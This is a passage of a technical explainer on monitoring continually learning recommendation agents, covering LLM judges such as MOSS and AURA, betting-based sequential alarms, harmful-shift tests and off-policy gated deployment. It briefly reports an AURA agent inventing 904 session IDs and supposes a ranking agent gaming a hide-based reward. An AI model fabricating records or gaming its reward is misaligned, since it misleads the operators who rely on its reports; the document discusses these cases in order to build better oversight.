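This is the share of showings that would have to go to different items to turn one distribution into the other. The table compares a policy saved on 1 March with two possible later policies.

| Policy | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | H | d from 1 March |
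|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.96 | 0 |
| More concentrated | 60% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Order reversed | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 0.96 | 0.30 |

Entropy doesn't register the reversal at all, and distance gives the same value for two very different changes, so an operator needs both.

The comparison should also use the same visits for both policies. Otherwise a change in the readers or the available stories may look like a change in the policy. An operator can take 10,000 recent visits from the log, compute both policies' probabilities for each visit, and average d over the visits. Comparing each topic's total showings instead can hide a complete reversal. Suppose half of the visits are on phones and half on desktops, and the old policy always shows sport on phones and politics on desktops. If the new policy does the opposite,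 each topic still gets half of all showings, but d is 1 on every visit.

Position in a ranked list also matters, because readers are less likely to see items further down. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) compares news recommendations with a measure that accounts for this. The measure uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common alternative to d that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

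Some concentration exists before ranking. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account gets an equal share and close to 1 when one account gets nearly everything. Among the accounts that participants followed, the most active tenth wrote more than half of the tweets, and the coefficient was 0.72. For the tweets that Twitter showed, it was 0.83. An operator who looked only at the second figure would attribute to the ranking inequality that mostly existed before it.

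None of these numbers measures whether the items suit the person who sees them. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check this at Target. Every four hours, the model scores a sample of live recommendations from 1 to 10 for relevance, and a score of 3 or less triggers an alert. A second prompt sorts the low scores by likely cause.

Over more than six months, the alerts led engineers to two confirmed defects. One was a calculation error that spoiled recommendations for rarely viewed items in a few categories. These items get so little traffic that overall click rates could easily have hidden the error. The other defect put an adult horror paperback among the suggestions for a children's board book.

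The judge makes many mistakes, though. Measured against human labels, the deployed version caught 58% of the bad recommendations, and only 53% of those it flagged were bad. The judge's supplier may also change the underlying model without notice. Periodically rescoring a fixed set of recommendations can reveal whether the judge has changed.

### Guardrail metrics and separate groups

Complaints, hides, returns and survey answers are closer to harm, but they are sparse and often late. If readers complain about 1 page view in 10,000, a rise to 1.5 can't be detected over 10,000 views. Over a million views, complaints rise from 100 to 150, and chance alone would usually move them by about 10, so the increase is detectable. MSN, at a thousand requests a second, reaches a million in 17 minutes, but Complex, with about 35,000 events a day, needs four weeks. Even on a busy site, it can take weeks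 to learn that a purchase was returned.

A guardrail metric is useful partly because the agent doesn't train on it. If an operator adds hides to the reward, the agent may learn to favour stories whose readers rarely use the hide button, whether or not they like the stories. The operator then needs a separate check, such as a survey. Changes to the page also affect these metrics, since a smaller hide button will probably mean fewer hides.

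Averages can conceal serious harm to a minority. Suppose that after an update, 90% of readers hide 3 stories in every 1,000 instead of 4, while the other 10% hide 10 instead of 4. The overall rate falls from 4 to 3.7, which looks like an improvement, but the smaller group's rate is now twice the limit of 5.

Results for groups can also be more stable than the overall result. In an offline comparison of two algorithms, *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) reports that the better one narrowed the gap in recommendation quality between men and women without lowering average quality for men. When the researchers repeated the test, the algorithms' relative overall performance varied, but the narrower gap persisted.

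### AI agents that look for failures

Breaking results down by group works only if someone has thought of the right groups. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system that searches for failures more widely, built by engineers at the Walt Disney Company and tested on two streaming platforms. An AI judge reads each session, a record of what the service showed and what the viewer did, and labels it good or bad. Other AI agents sort the bad sessions into categories, merge duplicates, examine samples from the categories they keep and suggest causes. Another agent checks those findings against the sessions. The system then reads the recommender's code and drafts changes for engineers to review.

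The judges labelled 18,901 of 96,801 sessions bad on the first platform and 4,154 of 101,594 on the second. These rates aren't comparable because the two judges had different instructions. On both platforms, the largest category of bad sessions was recommendations in genres that didn't match the viewer's tastes, at 48% on one and 46% on the other. The two runs cost $349 and $253, and judging individual sessions accounted for more than 90% of each bill.

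AURA's severity ratings depend on how common a problem is, not how much harm it does. On the second platform, age-inappropriate suggestions appeared in 76 bad sessions and got the lowest rating, although one such suggestion to a child may matter more than many dull ones. The original rule kept only categories with at least 5% of the bad sessions, which would have excluded age-inappropriate suggestions, so Kim and colleagues changed it to keep smaller categories too.

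The AI agents also need checking. In an early run, one of them invented 904 session IDs and attached real collection names to them, so Kim and colleagues added software that removes any ID absent from the input. A panel of three AI models later reviewed about 200 of the judge's verdicts per platform, and a majority of the panel agreed with 96% of them on the first platform and 88% on the second. The team has not yet had people audit the diagnoses.

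AURA also does not show that its diagnoses lead to better rankings. It proposed two code changes to fix the genre problem on the second platform, and neither improved the ranking in the 1,911 affected sessions. Its speed is another limit for an agent that keeps learning. The full run on the first platform took about 26 hours, and an agent on MSN's schedule would go through about 310 policies in that time. Engineers could trace a bad session to the policy that produced it only if the log included the policy's version.

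## Setting alarms that can be checked all the time

A ranking agent that updates every few minutes needs an alarm that software can check just as often. Suppose an operator tolerates readers hiding at least one story in up to 2% of sessions and wants to know promptly if the rate reaches 3%. The recorded rate will sometimes exceed 2% by chance, so the alarm needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real.

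### Why an ordinary test raises false alarms

The usual rule is a significance test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, provided the operator runs it once on a sample size fixed in advance. Repeating the test as data arrive makes a false alarm more likely with every look. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the resulting false-alarm rates for medical trials that compare two equally good treatments.

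| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten separate tests, each on fresh data, would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The figure in the table is lower because each look reuses the earlier data, but it keeps rising with more looks, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) makes the same point about online A/B tests. An operator who tested after each of MSN's five-minute updates would reach the thousandth look in three and a half days.

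Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look, about 1.06% for ten looks and 0.75% for twenty. This works for a trial whose committee meets a known number of times, but a live ranker is checked indefinitely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried dividing the permitted error among infinitely many looks, in shares inversely proportional to the square of the look's number. If the total is 5%, the hundredth look gets about 0.0003%. This test is valid, but it is slow to detect drift because it ignores the overlap in data between looks.

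False alarms are common in practice too. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested monitors that detect changes in AI judges, which score other models' output. An ordinary test on a rolling window raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test based on betting did so on about 3%. Engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore or disable the monitor, which *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) calls alarm fatigue.

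### An alarm built from bets

The alarm can be pictured as a gambler who doubts that the hide rate is at most 2%. She starts with a stake of 1 and bets on every session. Each session multiplies her stake by the probability of its outcome at the feared rate of 3%, divided by the probability at the tolerated rate of 2%. A hide therefore multiplies her stake by 1.5, and a session without one multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. The alarm sounds when her stake reaches 20.

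If the hide rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier on the bettor's stake is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, she loses on average. A large stake is therefore evidence that the rate is above 2%.

By Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, if a stake starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no expected gain at any step, the chance that it ever reaches b is at most 1/b. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as she has 20. Her expected final stake is at most 1, because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable. Since the stake is never negative, if she reaches 20 with probability q, her expected final stake is at least 20q. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. The bound covers the whole future, so software can check the stake after every session without using up any error allowance.

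The bound also holds while the agent keeps learning. It requires only that, given everything that has happened so far, the next session has at most a 2% chance of a hide. The agent can change its policy between any two sessions, even in response to earlier hides, and the gambler still has no expected gain. She can also change her multipliers, provided she chooses each one before seeing that session's outcome.

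However, the condition must hold for each session, so an average of 2% isn't enough. If one annoyed reader hides stories in six sessions in a row, the chance of a hide in each session after the first is far above 2%, and those six sessions alone multiply the stake by 11. Using one randomly chosen session per reader avoids most of this problem.

To find how long detection takes, it helps to add logarithms instead of multiplying stakes. At a hide rate of 3%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

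0.03 × ln 1.5 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.98) ≈ 0.00222 per session.

The alarm threshold is ln 20, about 3.00, which takes about 1,350 sessions to reach. Readers hide stories in about 40 of those sessions, compared with the 27 expected at the tolerated rate. Because these counts are small, the timing varies a good deal by chance, and roughly one run in ten would take more than twice as long.

### Catching a smaller rise

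The bet on 3% can miss a real breach of the limit. If the hide rate rises to 2.2%, the logarithm of the gambler's stake falls by 0.0011 per session on average, so she loses about two-thirds of her stake every 1,000 sessions. Her stake tends to grow only when the rate is above about 2.47%.

A bet aimed at a hide rate of 2.2%, with multipliers of 1.1 for a session with a hide and 0.978/0.98 for one without, grows when the true rate is 2.2%. It needs about 30,300 sessions to reach 20, because that rate produces only two more hides per 1,000 sessions than a rate of 2%.

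The operator can combine the two bets by putting half of the starting stake on each and adding up the results. The combined game is still fair, so the threshold stays at 20. At worst, one half has to grow fortyfold to reach the threshold alone. Detection then takes up to about 1,670 sessions at 3%, some 300 more than before, and up to about 37,300 at 2.2%. An operator who doesn't know how large the rise will be can spread the stake over many rates in the same way. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that allowing unrestricted looks generally makes a test somewhat less sensitive than a single test at a fixed sample size.

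The operator can also estimate the hide rate by betting, using the method developed in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). The operator runs a separate bet against every possible rate and discards a rate once the bet against it reaches 20. The remaining rates form an interval, which usually narrows as data arrive. With 95% probability the true rate is never discarded, however often anyone checks. A series of intervals with this property is called a confidence sequence. Confidence sequences can also help to judge a policy that no user has seen yet.

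### Testing for harmful shift

A fixed limit of 2% suits an operator who knows what level is acceptable. Another operator may only know how the tested policy performed on a sample, and may want an alarm if the live system does noticeably worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for this case. It tracks risk, the average of some measured loss, such as the share of sessions with a hide.

The operator first computes an upper bound U on the original risk from the test sample, then chooses a tolerance ε. While the system is in use, a confidence sequence supplies a lower bound L on the average risk so far. The alarm sounds when

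L > U + ε.

MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, a guide to a software version of the test, gives an example where U is 0.080 and the tolerance is 0.05. The alarm sounds when the lower bound, L, exceeds their sum, 0.130. If U has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and L has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

The betting intervals assume a constant rate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence for drifting data, one that covers the running average. It requires independent observations and a loss with known limits, but it allows the data's distribution to keep changing.

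The tolerance keeps changes that do little damage from raising the alarm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and tested whether its error rate had risen by 10%. Moving the digits within the frame consistently raised the alarm, although this looks like the mildest distortion to a person. Other distortions that were plainly visible did not consistently do enough damage to raise it. In a second experiment, with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised the alarm. An alarm that responded to any change in the images would probably have sounded for all of these distortions.

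Those networks stayed fixed, but *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to image classifiers that keep adjusting while in use. The loss at each step comes from the version running at that step, and the test compares the average loss with the original model's risk. For a ranking agent, it would compare the average hide rate across all versions so far with the hide rate of the version the operator tested. The guarantee still holds when the model changes, for the same reason as with the bets.

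### When the change comes late

An average over all past sessions responds slowly to change. If the hide rate jumps to 3% after a million sessions at 2%, the running average takes another million sessions to reach 2.5%. Checking more often doesn't help, because the test tracks the average over all sessions, while the operator wants to know how the system is doing now.

The single bet has the same weakness. At a rate of 2%, rare large gains balance frequent small losses, so the game is fair but the typical stake still shrinks. After a million good sessions, the stake is typically less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. If the rate then rose to 3%, the stake would need about 880,000 sessions to reach 20. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its monitor for probability forecasts, which may miss a change that follows a long stable period.

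GLIDE's software tutorial *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates such a delay. An AI assistant gives false answers in 28% of conversations, and the limit is 30%. After week 15, the rate climbs to 63% over 30 weeks. A running-average monitor that is valid under repeated looks raises its alarm in week 38, when the true weekly rate is about 55% but the average since the start is only about 36%. The tutorial allows a 30% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would take longer. Ordinary weekly intervals do no better, since they raise their first alarm in week 10, before the rate starts to climb. On a stable stream, they raise four false alarms in 50 weeks, while the valid monitor raises none.

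CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, deals with late change by resetting the gambler's stake to 1 whenever it drops below 1. If a jump comes after a million good sessions, she still has at least 1, so she doesn't need time to recover from earlier losses.

A test that can always restart will eventually raise a false alarm by chance, so the operator can no longer limit the probability of ever having one. The guarantee instead covers the average time to a false alarm, known as the average run length.

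A threshold of b makes the average wait before a false alarm at least b sessions. This follows from a betting argument in which a new gambler arrives with a stake of 1 at every session. After t sessions the gamblers have brought t in total, and in a fair game their expected total is still t. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches b, the average wait must be at least b sessions. CUSUM tracks only the richest gambler, who can't have more than the total, so its average wait is at least as long. *E-detectors* (2022) generalises this argument to many kinds of data, without requiring independent observations from one unchanging distribution.

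The old threshold of 20 now guarantees an average of only 20 sessions between false alarms, so the operator has to raise it. A threshold of one million guarantees an average of at least a million sessions. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. At a hide rate of 3%, it rises to about 6,240 sessions, compared with 880,000 for the bet that never restarts. If sessions are independent and the hide rate is steady at 2%, the true average gap between false alarms is much longer than the guarantee. An operator who trusts those assumptions can use simulation to find a lower threshold and detect harm sooner.

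A long average time to a false alarm can also hide early false alarms. An alarm that sounds immediately half of the time, and after two million sessions otherwise, also averages about a million sessions. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that alarms built from bets in this way, with threshold b, have at most a t/b chance of a false alarm within the first t sessions. With a threshold of one million, the chance within the first 10,000 sessions is at most 1%.

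Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a way to restart the test for harmful shift, which is to start a new copy at every time step and raise the alarm when any copy does. Lorden's 1971 result implies that if each copy has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. Guaranteeing an average of at least a million steps therefore requires setting δ to one in a million instead of 5%.

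### When outcomes arrive late

All of these alarms depend on whether each session went badly, which may take time to find out. Pocock faced the same problem with tumours that take weeks to respond. His answer was to wait the same fixed period for every patient, such as three months, before counting the result, which delays each analysis by that period.

A ranker's alarm also needs to wait the same time before counting each session, whether or not the session contains a hide. A hide is known as soon as it happens, but a session can be confirmed as having no hide only when the wait ends. Suppose 600 sessions start within ten minutes and 12 of them contain a hide, exactly the tolerated 2%. If the software counts hides immediately and other sessions after ten minutes, the 12 hides multiply the stake by 130 and set off the alarm. Counting all 600 sessions together would multiply the stake by 0.31.

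Waiting also carries a risk because people continue to use the suspect policy. On a site with 100,000 sessions a day, three million more sessions pass during a 30-day wait for product returns before the first outcome can be counted.

### When most outcomes are missing

Other outcomes, such as survey answers, never arrive for most sessions. For such cases, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the first model's errors. They then use data with known outcomes, called labels, to choose a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones. In use, the test tracks how often the estimate exceeds the cut-off.

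For a ranker, the second model might flag sessions in which the reader was probably dissatisfied. Suppose it flags 10% of all sessions in the original sample, with 6% being truly bad and 4% harmless. If it later flags 15%, the test subtracts the expected 4% of mistakes to estimate that at least 11% of all sessions are bad, before allowing for chance. The method adds an assumption, and the estimate is valid only if it holds: harmless sessions flagged by the model must make up no more than 4% of all sessions, averaged over the time so far.

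Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. It caught 83% of the shifts that the same test would have flagged if given the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, when given the estimated errors directly, caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The method's result is encouraging because the second model predicted errors poorly and only had to rank them roughly.

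Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income from US census data in one state in 2014, then applied them to other states and years. The new method caught only 48% of harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the simpler one, although fewer than 2% of the new method's alarms were false. So when a label-free alarm doesn't go off, that is only weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

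Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep some true outcomes and use predictions to stretch them further. In its basic form, their estimate is

average predicted loss on unlabelled cases + (average true loss − average predicted loss) on labelled cases.

Suppose a model predicts that 6% of 10,000 recent readers were dissatisfied. Among 200 other readers who answered a survey, it predicts that 7% were dissatisfied, but 9% say they were. The corrected estimate for recent readers is 6% + (9% − 7%) = 8%. A poor model makes this estimate noisier without biasing it, so the method needs no assumption about the model's accuracy. But it does need fresh labels at every step, from cases that represent the rest. Surveys often don't provide such labels, because the readers who answer may differ from those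 who don't.

Zhang and colleagues' method raised the alarm only modestly sooner than a test that used only labels. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to an image classifier's inputs and supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only test at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free test raised no alarm in the period. In an experiment on a question-answering language model, the risk passed the limit at step 280. Zhang and colleagues' method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only test at about step 530. Unless stated otherwise, these experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, well above the 5% used here, and none involved a ranker.

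### Whether a proxy survives a new policy

A predictor of dissatisfaction learns from sessions that an earlier policy produced. If the agent keeps learning, the predictor's predictions may not mean the same thing after an update.

The predictor may become less reliable when the policy changes. Suppose readers under the old policy mostly saw long articles, so a short visit usually meant disappointment, and the predictor learned to flag short visits. If the new policy shows more brief summaries, satisfied readers leave sooner and the predictor flags them. This breaks the assumption of Amoukou and colleagues and may cause a false alarm. Missing real harm is worse. If the new policy finds lurid stories that annoy readers but keep them reading longer, the predictor flags fewer sessions and no alarm is raised. Their guarantee doesn't cover this error because it only limits false alarms. Training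 also makes this error more likely when the predictor relies on the same clicks and watch time as the reward.

Schirmer and colleagues reduce the problem for classifiers by choosing a new cut-off for every version of the model. They run each version on the same labelled images and compare its confidence with its errors. This works because the correct label for an image is the same whichever model classifies it. Old survey answers do depend on the policy, because they describe what readers thought of the stories it chose. They don't show what the same readers would have thought of a new policy's choices.

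Monitoring a ranker therefore requires some fresh answers under each new policy, or at least under each day's run of policies. The prediction-powered method suits this better than either label-free test. A label-free measure can still give operators a reason to collect more answers. Naveed and colleagues similarly say that operators can see drift in a model's predictions without labels, but that this drift alone does not show that performance has worsened.

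### Patterns within a session

Some sessions produce a series of rewards, such as clicks on successive pages, instead of one yes-or-no outcome. These rewards depend on one another, and later ones may vary more. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for falling rewards that uses this structure. The test treats each episode, which for a ranker could be a session, as independent of the others.

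The basic test gives less weight to noisy steps. For example, if two independent steps have reward variances of 1 and 100, and both average rewards fall by 1, the unweighted total falls by 2. The total's standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only 0.2 standard deviations. Weighting each step by the inverse of its variance makes the same fall about 1 standard deviation. The weights also account for correlations between steps.

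To set the threshold, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from earlier records and join them into thousands of artificial stable runs. They choose the threshold at which 5% of these runs trigger an alarm. This controls false alarms only over a chosen number of episodes.

They tested the method on simulated control tasks, and the false alarm rate stayed close to 5%. In a pendulum-balancing task, a test on the average reward did not detect a tripling of the penalty for each movement. Their tests detected every increase in that penalty, usually within a few episodes. However, when they lengthened the pendulum, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the basic test failed. A variant that focuses on the steps with the largest falls also performed poorly when the pendulum changed, but running it alongside two ordinary tests gave reliable results in every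 scenario.

The method assumes a fixed agent, but each update to a ranking agent can change the usual pattern of rewards within a session, so a threshold based on old sessions may no longer be valid. The method therefore suits a frozen reference policy better than the learning agent. A fall in the reference policy's reward would point to a change in the environment, because the policy has stayed the same.

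### Two thousand alarms at once

An operator who tracks 20 metrics in each of 100 groups of readers has 2,000 pairs of metric and group to monitor. If each pair has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there could be 100 false alarms even if nothing is wrong.

The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% equally among the pairs. Each pair then gets 0.0025%, and its threshold rises from 20 to 40,000. The delay rises much less because it depends on the logarithm of the threshold. If every pair behaves like the hide rate, detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 4,800 sessions instead of 1,350. The correction remains valid when the metrics depend on one another, as complaints and hides surely do.

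The table compares this with alarms that restart. The last column gives the delay if the rise to 3% follows a million good sessions.

| Alarm | Threshold | Limit on false alarms | Delay from the start | Delay after a million good sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | 20 | 5% chance of ever having one | 1,350 | 880,000 |
| One restarted bet | 1 million | At least a million sessions between them on average | 6,240 | 6,240 |
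| 2,000 bets | 40,000 | 5% chance of ever having one | 4,800 | 880,000 |
| 2,000 restarted bets | 40 billion | 5% chance of one during each pair's first million sessions | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The last row follows from Ramdas's bound. Each alarm has at most a t/b chance of having gone off falsely by session t, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 2,000 × 1 million / 40 billion, or 5%. Even this demanding arrangement needs only about eight times as many sessions as one simple bet.

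When an update harms many groups at once, the operator can use a less strict rule. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) combines bets with a method that limits the expected share of reports that are false. A single pair still needs a stake of 40,000 to be reported, but if ten pairs have each reached 4,000, the method reports all ten. This takes about 3,740 sessions instead of 4,800.

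They also prove that this limit can't hold for restarted alarms at every moment when an operator might stop and act. Even if nothing has changed, a restarted alarm eventually sounds, so an operator who waits for the first report gets a list in which every entry is false, however long the wait. Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead limit the error in proportion to the expected length of monitoring.

These delays are measured in sessions within each group. If a group makes up 1% of readers, the whole site needs about 480,000 sessions to get 4,800 from that group, which takes nearly five days at 100,000 sessions a day. For a group that makes up 0.01% of readers, it takes 16 months.

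The operator can divide the 5% unequally. For example, the ten pairs that matter most, such as complaints from children's accounts, can share half of it. Each of those pairs then has a threshold of 400 and a delay of about 2,700 sessions. The other 1,990 pairs share the rest, and their delay rises only from about 4,800 sessions to 5,100. The operator has to choose the ten before seeing the data, because picking the pairs that already look bad would bring back the false alarms that the correction removed.

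## Testing an update before it serves everyone

The alarms described so far detect harm from a policy that readers are already using. An operator can stop some bad updates before they reach readers, because the current policy's log also contains evidence about policies that have not been deployed.

### Estimating a new policy from the old one's log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would have done from data that another policy collected. Suppose the current policy shows article a to a visitor with context x with probability h(a | x), which is the logged propensity, and a candidate would show it with probability π(a | x). If r(x, a) is the average reward for that article and visitor, the candidate's average reward is

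V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a) ].

Multiplying and dividing each term by h(a | x) leaves the total unchanged:

V(π) = E[ Σₐ h(a | x) × (π(a | x) / h(a | x)) × r(x, a) ].

This is an average over the choices that the current policy makes, and the log is a sample of those choices. The operator can therefore multiply each logged reward by the weight w = π(a | x) / h(a | x) and average over all n visits:

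V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ.

Agarwal and colleagues built this method, called inverse propensity scoring (IPS), into MSN's learner, which could estimate a candidate policy's click rate while another policy served the page.

The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose the current policy explores on 33% of visits by drawing uniformly from 10 articles, so a rarely shown article has a propensity of 0.033. A candidate would always show that article, which has a click rate of 5%. In 100,000 logged visits, the article appears about 3,300 times and gets about 165 clicks. Weighting each click by 30.3 gives the correct rate of 5%, but the estimate depends entirely on those 165 clicks. Its variance per visit is 0.05/0.033 − 0.05², or about 1.51, compared with 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, if the candidate served readers directly. Estimating the click rate from the log therefore takes about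 32 times as many visits as a direct test. For a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point, that means 242,000 visits instead of 7,600. MSN would collect the 242,000 visits in four minutes and Complex in a week.

Most updates change much less than this. If the candidate keeps the current favourite on 90% of visits and shows a rarely shown article on the other 10%, evaluating it from the log takes only about 4.5 times as much data as a direct test. Small, frequent updates therefore need the least logged data to evaluate.

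A team can also use one log to evaluate many candidates. By Agarwal and colleagues' formula, the 95% intervals are only about 1.8 times as wide when evaluating 1,000 policies at once as when evaluating one. A direct test would have to split the readers into 1,000 groups.

The weights should average 1, so their average can be used to check the log without collecting more data. In the earlier example where an editor locked story B into the slot, the weights for a policy that always shows B average 1.2, which would have revealed the fault before anyone trusted the estimate.

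### Adding a prediction of the reward

Many operators already have a model q(x, a) that predicts the reward of each choice. A doubly robust estimate starts from those predictions and uses the log to correct their errors:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

The estimate is correct on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right, which is why it is called doubly robust. When the propensities are right, the second term cancels any bias in the predictions. When only the predictions are right, their errors average zero, so the wrong propensities don't bias the estimate.

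It also reduces noise, but the benefit may be small for clicks, because whether a particular reader clicks is still mostly chance. In the example with a propensity of 0.033, a model that correctly predicts a 5% click rate for every reader lowers the variance by 5%, from 1.51 to 1.44. If the reward were finishing a video, and 95% of viewers finished, a model that correctly predicted that rate for every viewer would cut the variance by about 95%.

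### Choices missing from the log

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs the current policy to give some probability to every choice the candidate might make. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls this condition full support. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) explains that without it, the bias depends on the expected reward of the choices the current policy never makes.

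Suppose a candidate policy would show a new kind of story on 20% of visits, and the current policy never shows such stories. Readers would click the new stories 8% of the time and everything else 4% of the time, so the candidate's true click rate is 4.8%. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates only 3.2%, because the current policy's logs contain no data on the new stories. The candidate therefore appears worse than the current policy, which has a 4% click rate, when it is actually better.

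For a guardrail metric, the same error makes a bad candidate look good. If readers would hide 15 in every 1,000 of the new stories and 4 in every 1,000 of the others, the true rate is 6.2 per 1,000, which is above the earlier limit of 5, but IPS gives 3.2.

The weights average 0.8 here, so the operator can at least see that something is missing. A common variant, self-normalised IPS, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits. It gives 4 hides per 1,000, in effect assuming that the new stories are like the old ones. A doubly robust estimate uses the model's prediction for the new stories, with no data to correct it.

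Even when an agent never chooses at random, its data may still allow some comparison between choices. If the agent shows sport whenever a reader's score is above 0.5, readers at 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike but see different topics. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses such cases near the boundary to compare choices. These cases provide little information about readers far from the boundary.

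Ranked lists make the problem much worse because ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders. Evaluators usually address this with a click model, an assumption about how readers scan a list. In a position-based model, the chance of a click is the chance that a reader looks at a position times the chance that a reader who looks at the item clicks it. If a quarter of readers look at the fifth position and 1% of all readers click the item there, the model implies a 4% click rate at the top, provided everyone looks there. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the model matches the way readers actually scan.

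### Keeping the candidate waiting until it wins

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) turns these estimates into a release rule called gated deployment. The current policy serves everyone while the candidate is held in staging. Each visit contributes wr − r, whose average is the candidate's reward minus the current policy's. A confidence sequence tracks that difference, so software can check it after every visit. The candidate replaces the current policy once the whole interval is above zero, and the operator discards the candidate if the whole interval is below zero.

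The rule was tested on images of handwritten digits recast as a bandit problem, not on a live ranker. A policy guessed which of ten digits an image showed and received a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The logging policy gave every digit at least a 1% chance, which capped the importance weights at 100. The candidate was a stronger classifier, with a reward about 0.17 higher than the logging policy's. On average over five runs, the rule accepted the candidate after 657 samples. An A/B test with the same 1% error allowance needed 440 samples, and the candidate served 220 of them.

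The gate needed about 50% more data than the A/B test, but it exposed nobody to an unproven policy. The A/B test would have given the candidate 220 cases even if it had been the worse classifier. In this data, a reward predictor greatly improved the lower end of the interval, as expected when the candidate is right 94% of the time. The improvement would be smaller for clicks.

A gain of 17 percentage points is also far larger than most ranker updates produce. If the candidate that departs from the favourite on 10% of visits earns a 6% click rate there instead of 5%, the overall gain is 0.1 percentage points. The gate needs about 1.7 million visits for that gain to equal three standard errors, and so does an A/B test split evenly between the policies. Both would need more with continuous checking. Collecting 1.7 million visits takes about half an hour at a thousand requests a second, and an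 agent on MSN's schedule would produce about six more versions in that time. It takes seven weeks on a site like Complex. A gate therefore suits daily or weekly releases on a busy site, while the learner keeps training in the background.

Karampatziakis and colleagues assume that one fixed policy collects the data from an unchanging population. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes both assumptions. Its method allows the policy that serves readers to keep learning, and the mix of visitors and the rewards to change. When they change, the method tracks the candidate's average reward over time. It also doesn't require a known maximum weight. This helps when a policy makes some choice 20% of the time for most people but 0.1% of the time for a small group, because a few possible weights of 1,000 no longer widen the interval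 for everyone.

The method also requires agents to explore using random draws, which excludes Target's. Earlier choices must not affect later visitors or their responses if the estimate is to describe what would have happened under the candidate from the start. A recommender that changes its users' tastes violates this condition, so the gate compares the policies only on readers whom the current policy has already influenced.

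### Test suites, shadow runs and small releases

Checks that use fewer resources can reject many candidate updates before any statistical comparison. The first is a fixed test suite of stored cases that every candidate must handle. For a ranker, it might include children's accounts, past election nights and known clickbait.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a gate on simulated robots. A new version of a skill had to pass held-out trials before it replaced the old one. The gate stopped all 12 of the faulty versions that the researchers planted, though they say its calibration nearly guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5% of the sound versions. At one sound update a day, that rate would block about 80 good updates a year. A separate detector, meant to catch drops in performance after release, found only 9 of 12.

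A test suite that checks only safety can mislead, so it has to test usefulness too. One robot safety filter cut rule violations by 98% to 100% on five tasks by discarding the robot's actions, but the robot then completed no tasks. A ranker that showed nothing would likewise get no complaints.

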